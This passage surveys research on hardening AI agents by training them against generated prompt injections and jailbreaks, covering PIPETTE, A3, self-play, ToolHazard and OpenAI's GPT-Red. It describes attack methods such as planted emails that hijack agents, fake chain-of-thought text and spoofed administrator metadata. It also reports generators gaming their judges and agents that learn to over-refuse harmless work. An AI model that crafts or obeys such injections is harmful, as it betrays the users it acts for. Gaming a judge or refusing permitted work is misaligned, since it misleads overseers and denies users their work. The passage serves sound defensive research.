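| Neither task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Injected task only | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose an agent that keeps working when attacked completes only the user's task in 60% of episodes, does only the injected task in 10%, and gets stuck in the other 30%. If the reward is only for avoiding the injected task, working earns an average of 0.9 and stopping earns 1, so training favours an agent that stops at anything suspicious. Such an agent may also abandon ordinary work, because honest emails contain instructions too, such as "please reply by Friday". Under the defence reward, working earns an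 average of 0.6 and stopping earns nothing.

The two remaining rewards differ when the risk to the agent is high. If working leads to the user's task alone 10% of the time and the injected task alone 30% of the time, working averages 0.1 under the defence reward and stopping earns 0, so the agent does better to keep working. Under T − A, working averages −0.2, so the agent does better to stop. A developer who wants the agent to stop and ask when the risk is high needs a penalty for completing the injected task, as in T − A.

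Filters placed around an agent can have the same fault as the avoidance reward. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a separate classifier that looks for injections in tool results. When it flags a result, the agent loses the whole result. Against one simple AgentDojo attack, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate per case on Qwen3-4B from 25.24% to zero. But the agent finished only 19.52% of the users' tasks, compared with 45.95% without the filter, because it also lost the information it needed for them.

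### What training costs on ordinary tasks

Even with the defence reward, the agents in PIPETTE's experiments got worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of 97 clean AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed after training on attacks from one of the three generators. The last column is for PIPETTE's own training method, which He and colleagues compared with the others only on PIPETTE's attacks.

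| Agent and source of attacks | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 49.48% | 54.64% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.86% | 53.61% | 60.82% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 61.86% | 58.76% | 59.79% | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 15.46% | 29.90% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.21% | 16.49% | 25.77% | not tested |
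| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 40.21% | 29.90% | 35.05% | 41.24% |

After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen lost the ability to do 12 of the 60 tasks it could do before, and Llama lost 24 of its 39. Agents trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their ability to do ordinary tasks in all six rows. But the supervised agents were harder to hijack in every row of the earlier comparison of the three attack collections. Some of that resistance may come from the agents doing less, since an agent that abandons a task early has fewer chances to carry out an injected one.

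He and colleagues suggest that the supervised agents learned to stop whenever a document contained text phrased as a command. For reinforcement learning, they blame the single score for the whole episode. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the user's task gets 0, the same as an agent that sends the attacker money, although the two need opposite corrections. A weak agent also has the same cold-start problem as generators. When all its attempts at a task fail, they all get the same score, so the update cannot even teach it to prefer stopping to obeying the attacker. Llama could complete only two in five tasks before training, which may be why it lost so much.

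### Rewarding individual tokens

In addition to using the defence reward, PIPETTE trains the agent to reason before each action about whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether every action it plans serves something the user authorised. A tool result may supply information for the user's goal but cannot add a new goal. The original agent writes the first examples of this reasoning when prompted, and a short stage of supervised training on them teaches the format. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scores how consistently the agent makes the checks.

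The other addition gives separate credit to each token. During training the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so it can tell the agent to ignore it. An agent in real use gets no such hint. After the agent has written its response without the hint, the program runs the same tokens through the agent twice more. One run adds an instruction to ignore the injected text, and the other adds an instruction to obey it. The token's score is

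r(token) = log ( probability with the "ignore" instruction / probability with the "obey" instruction )

Suppose the agent starts to pay the attacker. The token that names the attacker's account has a probability of 0.02 under the first instruction and 0.80 under the second, so its score is log(0.02/0.80) ≈ −3.7. A token that opens the user's bill, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, scores about +1.8. The program subtracts the batch average from each score, limits the size of each score, and adds the weighted result to the advantage for the whole episode. Within a single failed episode, training can therefore discourage the choice of account more than the useful steps before it.

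He and colleagues compare two instructions because adding any instruction changes the agent's probabilities. With the "ignore" instruction alone, the method might reward a side effect of the changed format, such as ending the reasoning early. Both instructions quote the injection in the same layout, so most of these side effects should cancel out.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B separates the two additions. The attack is ChatInject, on 420 AgentDojo cases.

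| Training | Attack success rate per case | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Defence reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The defence reward accounts for nearly all of the fall in successful attacks, and the reasoning checks bring the largest further gain in completing the user's task under attack. The token scores matter mainly on clean tasks, where they add four completed tasks out of 97. This leaves Qwen three tasks above its original level, a difference that could easily be chance. The attacks also contributed to the recovery. After supervised training on PIPETTE's collection, Qwen completed only three fewer clean tasks than it did originally, so the gap between 49.48% and 64.95% reflects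 both better attacks and better training.

After training with PIPETTE's method, two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer clean task. Qwen3.6-27B's drop was larger under attack. In the 40 cases with adaptive searches, it completed 39 of the users' tasks before training and 35 or 36 afterwards, depending on the search.

### How much ordinary work to include

Most developers mix attacks with ordinary tasks so that the agent keeps practising its normal job. The right proportion depends on what the agent will meet in use. If it handles a million tasks a day and 100 contain an injection, a 12-point fall in its completion rate on clean tasks leaves about 120,000 more tasks unfinished each day and prevents at most 100 attacks. A hijacked task may do much more harm than an unfinished one, but the developer has to make that judgement explicitly. The ordinary tasks also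 have to be hard enough, because clean emails that never contain a request can't teach an agent to tell an honest request from an injected one.

Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the reinforcement-learning stage when they trained a chat model against the jailbreaks their CHASE generator had found. The model already answered such prompts well, so its attempts differed too little in reward to teach it anything. About half of the 1,600 training prompts were plain harmful requests and the rest were successful jailbreaks. Answering a harmful request earned 0. Refusing earned

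0.55 + 0.45 × Q

where Q, from 0 to 1, combines the quality of the refusal with how well it steers the user towards something safe and useful. The curtest refusal therefore earned 0.55, so the model could always gain by refusing.

For the supervised stage that followed, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many replies to each jailbreak at a high temperature, which makes unusual replies more likely, and kept the best refusal as the training example. If the model never refused, another language model wrote the refusal. They added refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful replies to ordinary questions. They describe the mix both as three equal parts and as one harmless example for each harmful one, but these conflict, because three equal parts would contain two harmful examples for each harmless one.

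The finished model refused none of 100 ordinary questions, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%. The questions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of request. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, especially fiction and role-play. Many jailbreaks use these framings, so the model seems to have learned partly to refuse the framing itself, whether or not the request is harmful.

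Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, found that the right mixture of safety examples and ordinary data can differ sharply between models of about the same size. A3 is an automated system that repairs a safety failure by fine-tuning the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it devoted 85% of the training budget to ordinary data to keep the model from forgetting its general skills. Failures fell only slightly, by a little over two percentage points for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. With the settings that had worked for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama's score on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing on ten-option questions. The researchers recommend including safety examples in a model's general training instead of adding them afterwards.

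### Training both sides at once

With self-play, a model can train on attacks as they are collected. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one chat model alternate between writing attacks and answering them in a zero-sum game scored by a reward model. They prove that the model will answer any attack safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but as with the minimax-regret guarantee, nothing ensures that training gets there.

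Self-play, in which one model acts as both attacker and defender, reportedly found more varied attacks than an attacker trained against a fixed model, and produced a safer model than training against a fixed attacker. Letting each role reason privately before it wrote also reduced over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A drawback is that the model a developer plans to release has also been trained to write attacks. Using separate models for the two roles avoids this but needs more memory.

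Zero-sum rewards also share the minimax rule's weakness, because they still reward the generator for a question too confusing for anyone to answer helpfully. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus and colleagues (2025) train a separate attacker and defender in a game that is not zero-sum, so each side can have its own goal. A judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each reply, which they expect to be harder to exploit. A judge that is too generous to every reply can still rank two of them correctly. They report that the defender became both more helpful and more resistant to attack, so in their experiments safety did not have to come from refusing more.

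Markasserithodi and colleagues also describe CHASE as a repeated contest, but their published results come from one cycle. That cycle cut the average harmfulness score by 43.2% across five attack methods that the defender had not trained on. The reduction was only 20% to 28% for a method that reads each refusal and tries again, and one score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. An untested second cycle might have dealt with some of these attacks.

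### Cycling and past opponents

Repeated training can return an agent to failures it had already learned to avoid. Suppose an office assistant reads a forwarded message that asks it to change a meeting. The generator starts by impersonating a colleague, and the assistant learns to ignore requests in forwarded messages. The generator then switches to genuine requests that the assistant must act on to finish the user's task, and the assistant learns to trust forwarded requests again. Impersonation then works as well as it did at the start. Each model keeps beating the latest version of the other, but the assistant never learns to check who sent the message.

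Forgetting makes the problem worse. A neural network uses the same weights to respond to different attacks, so training on a new attack can undo its defence against an old one that no longer appears in training. A developer who tests only against the current generator would see steady progress and miss the lost defences.

The usual remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the current one. If half of the assistant's messages come from the impersonating generator and half from the one that sends genuine requests, always trusting and always ignoring both fail half the time, so the assistant can improve only by learning to tell the two apart. A theorem supports this approach for finite two-player zero-sum games. If each side always plays its best response to the average of everything the opponent has done, the two averages converge to an equilibrium. Language-model training only approximates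 those conditions, because the set of possible texts is enormous and neither side finds its exact best response.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang et al., 2025) applies the idea to tool-using agents by training the agent against all earlier saved versions of the attacker. *COvolve*'s mixture of old policies serves the same purpose in its programmed environments.

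A developer can store either old attacks or old generators. Stored attacks, like the stored mazes in level replay, are easy to rerun, but the agent may memorise their wording. A stored generator can write new attacks for new tasks, but the developer has to keep its weights and rerun it. In either case, if training is divided equally, the newest addition gets a smaller share as the pool grows. With 20 old generators and one new one, the newest would supply under 5% of the attacks, so the developer might reserve half of the training for it and divide the rest among the others.

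### Prompted agents that find and repair failures

Some developers prompt a capable language model instead of training a generator. ToolHazard uses language models to write whole environments as programs, including their databases, tools and rules. The attacker then looks for fields that an outsider could change and the agent reads during its normal task, such as a comment or an email body. It writes an injected task for the field and wraps it in one of six fixed strategies. The attacks therefore vary in setting but use only these six strategies, which Mou and colleagues list as a limitation.

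After filtering, 60 training environments produced 1,040 examples. Supervised training on successful runs without attacks used 711 of them, and reinforcement learning with the T − A reward in attacked environments used the other 329.

| Agent and training | Tasks completed, ToolHazard's tests | Attack success rate, ToolHazard's tests | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success rate, AgentDojo |
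|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 38.19% | 25.05% | 30.03% | 14.23% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised only | 67.29% | 29.88% | 37.93% | 14.65% |
| Qwen3-4B, full method | 70.68% | 22.76% | 41.73% | 7.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 67.64% | 36.10% | 43.05% | 29.16% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised only | 74.20% | 22.53% | 45.83% | 27.78% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 75.94% | 18.06% | 52.08% | 18.34% |

The attack success rate here is the average share of the injected task's checks that the agent's final state passed. Supervised training on clean runs made the smaller agent much more capable but slightly easier to attack, perhaps because it followed instructions better. The full method halved that agent's attack success rate on AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues say they saw no over-refusal, but they define task completion as completion under attack, so their completion figures are weak evidence about clean tasks.

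A3, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, starts from a single example of bad behaviour. A language model proposes kinds of request that might cause the same failure, tests them on the target, and uses the results to propose more. For each kind, A3 writes 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts, with the harmful part replaced. A second agent then tries up to 30 training mixtures, choosing each one based on the results of earlier attempts. The goal is a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on general skills, with as few false alarms on harmless requests as possible.

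On kinds of sycophancy left out of training, the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B failed 5.3% of the time and raised false alarms on 1.1% of harmless requests. On a separate published test of sycophancy, its sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, a much smaller improvement than on the requests A3 had written itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried generating ten times as many requests and training on only the 10% that drew the worst replies. For one kind of jailbreak, this left a failure rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3% on the validation requests. Training on only the most successful attacks was therefore not enough, though A3 also differed from this method in how it searched and weighted its data.

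Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, is a Claude-based system that searches for weaknesses in the company's safeguards. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and matched them in the other. It also broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours for each. In another test, it needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of reasoning information, while human experts needed about 102,200. These are Anthropic's own results, and they don't measure how well repairs to those weaknesses work.

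Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) tested the repair step in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma 4 12B model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The agent wrote its own training conversations, tried successive versions, and could check each on 338 development questions. It then ran its chosen version on 337 questions it had not used. A judge model graded each answer three times.

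| Model | Harmful help, of 663 verdicts | Refusals of harmless requests, of 348 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 470 | 0 |
| After repair | 1 | 25 |
| Google's official release | 26 | 8 |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than the official release but refused harmless requests about three times as often. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on any increase in these refusals. The final model's increase was 7.2 points, although the agent had selected it from versions that met the limit on the development questions. The exact rate is uncertain because the 348 verdicts came from only 116 harmless questions. An agent that keeps the best of many versions will also tend to pick one that happened to suit its development questions.

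In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extend this approach to ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Their agents propose both the training methods and the data, and optimise for several publicly available safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved general capability.

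## A complete run: OpenAI's GPT-Red

Most of the generators described so far attacked small models or benchmark copies of agents. OpenAI has also trained generators against its own products and described the process, from choosing what a generator may edit to testing the retrained model. A short account from December 2025 covers the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and a much fuller one from July 2026 covers GPT-Red, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6.

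### The browser-agent attacker of December 2025

The Atlas agent views web pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser, so a stranger can reach it through an email, attachment, calendar invitation or forum post. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against Atlas, and let the model test its drafts in a simulator.

The record of each test includes the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. This reasoning is most useful to the generator when a draft fails, because it can show whether the agent never reached the injected instruction or read it and distrusted the sender. The agent's actions alone would not distinguish these failures, which need different revisions.

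OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks take many steps and it is clear only at the end whether they worked. Earlier automated red teaming had mostly got models to produce a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call, while this generator could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the generator planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, and never wrote the reply.

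OpenAI released a security update because the generator had found a new class of attacks. It trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The announcement gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

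### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

GPT-Red attacks many kinds of agent, so its training needed a large supply of realistic tasks. Wallace and colleagues made them from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models' ordinary skills. A program starts the target agent on such a task, interrupts it at one step, and lets the generator edit a marked part of what the agent will read next. For example, if the agent is making slides from downloaded market reports, the generator may add or change a few of the reports. The user's request stays the same, and the judge can still check whether the agent completed it.

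| Setting | What the generator may change |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Connected services, such as email and calendars | One item the agent reads, such as the body of an email |
| Functions defined by a developer | The output of one call that returns outside content |
| Coding | Selected local files, or the output of one tool call |
| Computer use through screenshots | A marked region of a page, such as an advert or a comment |
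| Search results and documents | One image, added or substituted |
| Chat with conflicting instructions | One message with lower priority than the developer's rules |
| Jailbreaks | The user's side of the conversation |

The generator also receives a goal, such as sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacks in OpenAI's published samples include theft of cloud-service credentials, fraudulent payment instructions and the disabling of two-factor authentication.

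The generator may edit only what a real attacker could reach. An attacker may control part of a web page that the agent visits, but not the search tool that fetches it or the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. The generator usually sees only the user's latest message and the content it will replace. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. An image that replaces a document must keep the facts the agent needs for the user's task.

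A mixture of programs and language-model judges rejects attacks that break these limits, and rejected attacks receive no reward. Wallace and colleagues concluded from inspecting the results that the checks were highly effective, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. For jailbreaks, they added two more filters. One rejects requests that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a change of form, such as a translation. The other rejects text that does not resemble a plausible conversation.

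### One round of self-play

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Each round of self-play has seven steps.

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and gives the generator a goal and some limited information about the task.
3. The generator drafts attacks, tries them on the target model, and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
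4. The program checks that the attack obeys the limits, and gives a reward of 0 if it does not.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the target model continues its task from that point.
6. Judges score the generator on its goal and the target model on the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the program discards the trial runs in step 3, the generator's reward depends on how reliable its attack is. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, but it earns a reward only 30% of the time after submission. A generator that revises its attack until it works 90% of the time earns a reward three times as often.

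The generator tests its attacks using a terminal and a tool that runs the target model. It saves an attack as a file, and the tool returns the target's full run, feedback from judges and often the probability of each token. The generator can then edit the part of the attack that seems to have failed. It also learned to write programs that test many versions at once. In one chat task, it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

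Wallace and colleagues measured the value of these trials separately from training, using a frozen language model as the attacker. The model made either independent attempts at each case or the same number of attempts in sequence, where it could learn from earlier ones. Sequential attempts had a higher attack success rate per case, the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, and their lead grew with the number of attempts.

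The rewards for prompt injection are asymmetric. The generator earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the target model earns one when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the target ignores the injection but does the slides badly, neither earns a reward, so the generator gains nothing by filling the market reports with nonsense. In the chat tasks, a program can often check whether the target broke a stated rule, so one side's gain is usually the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer.

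Some generators learned to exploit the judges. In one chat task, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, so the generator asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program marked as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguity as a common trick. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of these tasks with better grading, intended to remove the ambiguity and make the judge harder to exploit.

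The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. According to Wallace and colleagues, no published safety training run has been larger. The training included ordinary tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its general skills, including following instructions. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it sells, so that its attacking skills stay out of those products.

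### How self-play affected the generator

Wallace and colleagues studied the training process in smaller experiments on the chat tasks. The generator began as an internal model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the target was a smaller GPT-5 model. The generator's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the target learned to resist that strategy. The generator began with plain attempts to override the developer's instructions and later found more complex strategies, including what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, which is text that imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target treats a planted conclusion as one it has already reached.

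The experiments showed little sign of the cycling that can undo the gains from repeated training. Later versions of the generator were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every saved version of the target. Targets trained through self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than targets trained against a frozen attacker, whether or not that attacker could test its drafts.

The researchers also tried training only the generator, against a fixed target. It became good at attacking that target but did worse on others, and it was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Self-play with only one target model often collapsed too.

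Training against many target models changed how much reward the generator could get from a single strategy. Suppose there are three targets, each weak to a different strategy. A generator with one strategy succeeds a third of the time, while one that tests the target first and then picks the matching strategy can succeed nearly every time. With only one target, a single strategy is enough. Training against several targets can therefore encourage varied strategies without an extra reward for variety, provided the targets have different weaknesses.

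To see whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, then ran the attacks that had worked against each model on the other eight. Some of the attacks failed, which suggests that the generator had adapted them to particular targets. But an attack can also fail on a second model because that model is generally more robust, so the experiment does not show how many distinct strategies the generator had learned. Their other evidence for variety comes mainly from reading the attacks.

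### Attacking unfamiliar systems

To test GPT-Red outside its training tasks, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Part of this 71-point gap comes from the testing tool. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 using the same tool is therefore a fairer measure of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

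In a second comparison, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker made three runs and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of GPT-Red's advantage precisely.

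OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending-machine business in its office run by an AI agent called Vendy. Vendy talks to customers in Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. It was built by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do practical jobs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. GPT-Red's goals were to get Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

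After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals against the live agent. To change the price, it used false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The result shows that attacks developed on a close copy can work on the original, but it covers only one system and three goals, and an outside attacker would rarely have such a copy. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says tests of new safeguards are under way.

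### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it, without further updates, to write prompt injections for the reinforcement-learning stage of GPT-5.6, a family made up of the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. The reported results use several denominators.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, competition scenarios | Scenarios with a successful attack | 84% |
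| GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol, similar scenarios | Successful attacks per query to the model | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attacks per query to the model | 0.05% |
| Fixed set of fake chain-of-thought attacks | Attacks resisted | 5.2% for GPT-5.1, 95.9% for GPT-5.6 |
| Attacks and task types withheld from training | Runs in which GPT-5.6 successfully defended itself | Over 50%, up to 89% |
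| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | Attacks resisted by GPT-5.6 | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The 84% in the top two rows is a share of scenarios, while the 3.77% is a per-query rate, which OpenAI defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target model. The difference between them is therefore not a fall in attack success. A generator that needed 25 queries to break each scenario and then stopped would score 4% per query while breaking every scenario. The per-query rates can be compared with one another, and they fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

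TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates describe the models without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so Wallace and colleagues think they overstate what a real attacker would achieve. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a rate near 4% still matters for an agent that faces hundreds or thousands of attempts. Direct injections succeed 0.05% of the time, or about once in 2,000 queries.

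The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% concerns only fake chain-of-thought attacks, which Wallace and colleagues collected from a generator that specialised in them. GPT-5.1 had been trained to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, but not against this generator. Several releases came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and the two models will have differed in many other ways. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would have isolated their effect, but the reported comparison is with GPT-5.1.

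According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, over 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but 23% is about six times the per-query rate for indirect injections. Because the strongest attacks are the ones most likely to work, neither figure predicts how often either model would fail in ordinary use.

The withheld tests measure whether GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Wallace and colleagues ran a batch of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a target model and ranked them by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld from training one collection of tasks from each kind of setting, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6's average success rate as a defender ranged from just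 over 50% to 89% across these tests. Some errors come from ambiguous tasks or faulty judges, so even a perfect model could not always score 100%.

These results show that the benefits of training on GPT-Red's attacks carried over to stronger attacks and to coding tasks, which GPT-5.6's injection training had left out. GPT-Red had trained on coding tasks, so the coding test used tasks that were new to GPT-5.6 but the same attacker. GPT-5.6 still failed nearly half the time on at least one of the withheld tests.

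### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI designed the generator, the judges and most of the tests, and it reports the results. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should resist GPT-Red better than it resists attackers that use other methods. The human-written attacks are a partial check on this because they came from outside OpenAI's training loop. But human attackers had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left little room to show improvement, and they did not revise their attacks for GPT-5.6.

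Outside research suggests that the low rates do not hold against an attacker trained against the model itself. The generator from *Climbing the Hill*, which was trained this way, succeeded in most of its single attempts against Luna and nearly a fifth of those against Terra, although its tasks differ from OpenAI's.

OpenAI's scores on older, known injections also make it harder to credit GPT-Red with all of the progress. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

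| Known attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

Most of the improvement on connected services came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It is unclear whether a learned generator contributed, because the paper says OpenAI began training on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, while the announcement says it began with GPT-5.3. On search and function calls, the largest improvement was from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, which fits better with a contribution from GPT-Red.

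GPT-Red trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy. The system card's jailbreak test uses such conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on it as GPT-5.5. The gains therefore appeared mainly where GPT-Red had trained most, which makes it more plausible that GPT-Red caused them. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

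OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and that its greater resistance did not come merely from refusing legitimate requests. The evidence again comes from OpenAI's own tests.

Some outside information supports the value of GPT-Red's attacks. After MIT Technology Review first published its article, a separate team told the magazine that it had devised a very similar fake chain-of-thought attack at around the same time. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version first, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. For users, it matters more that people without GPT-Red reached the same strategy, because it means GPT-Red found an attack that real attackers could also find.

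Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that the self-play approach was good and the results looked very promising. She also wanted to know where human testing is most needed. OpenAI already combines human and automated testing by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person found and asking for all its variations.

Simon Willison, who wrote about prompt injection against GPT-3 in 2022, commented on GPT-5.6's system card before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. He thought that training by the large AI companies was making injections much harder, citing 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That example also shows that strong resistance does not depend on GPT-Red. Willison still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

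### Later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting, because most people use them that way. The new versions resisted known injections about as well as the earlier, fast "Instant" models. Wallace and colleagues compared models at roughly high reasoning, so the gains they report may be smaller at faster settings.

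OpenAI has also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Its search on GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours. OpenAI says that the search helped it extend the safeguards around GPT-5.6, and that it did more to make its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resist jailbreaks on its own.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs, and credits new safety training techniques. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and attacked it with its latest internal red-teaming models. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra handles difficult requests, including some written by human red-teamers, more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. GPT-5.6 had made little progress in this area, but OpenAI does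 not separate the effect of its learned attackers from that of the other training changes.

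## Testing whether the agent became safer

Training an agent on a generator's attacks usually lowers that generator's success rate, but the agent may have learned to resist only the attacks the generator uses most. Suppose 95% of a generator's attacks rely on the claim that the user's task is already finished, the other 5% use different strategies, and every attack succeeds. If the agent learns to ignore that one claim, the generator's success rate drops from 100% to 5%, but an attacker who uses only the other strategies still succeeds every time.

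Rerunning old failures is an even weaker test. Uesato and colleagues started each of five simulated humanoids from every pose that had made it fall during training. One no longer fell from any of those poses but still fell from others.

### Five tests in rising order of severity

1. The developer draws new samples from the training generator, on tasks the agent has not met. An agent that has only memorised the training texts fails here.
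2. The developer tests on types of task withheld from training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and coding tasks. The attacker is still the one the agent trained against.
3. The developer brings in a different generator, trained separately or built on another method.
4. The developer retrains a generator against the hardened agent, so that it looks for whatever weaknesses the training left or created.
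5. Human attackers who know how the defence works try to break it, with time to revise their attempts.

Researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker, which He and colleagues distinguish. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the agent repeatedly and revises its attack based on the results. The searches in PIPETTE's 40-case test may have been iterative-adaptive without being defence-adaptive.

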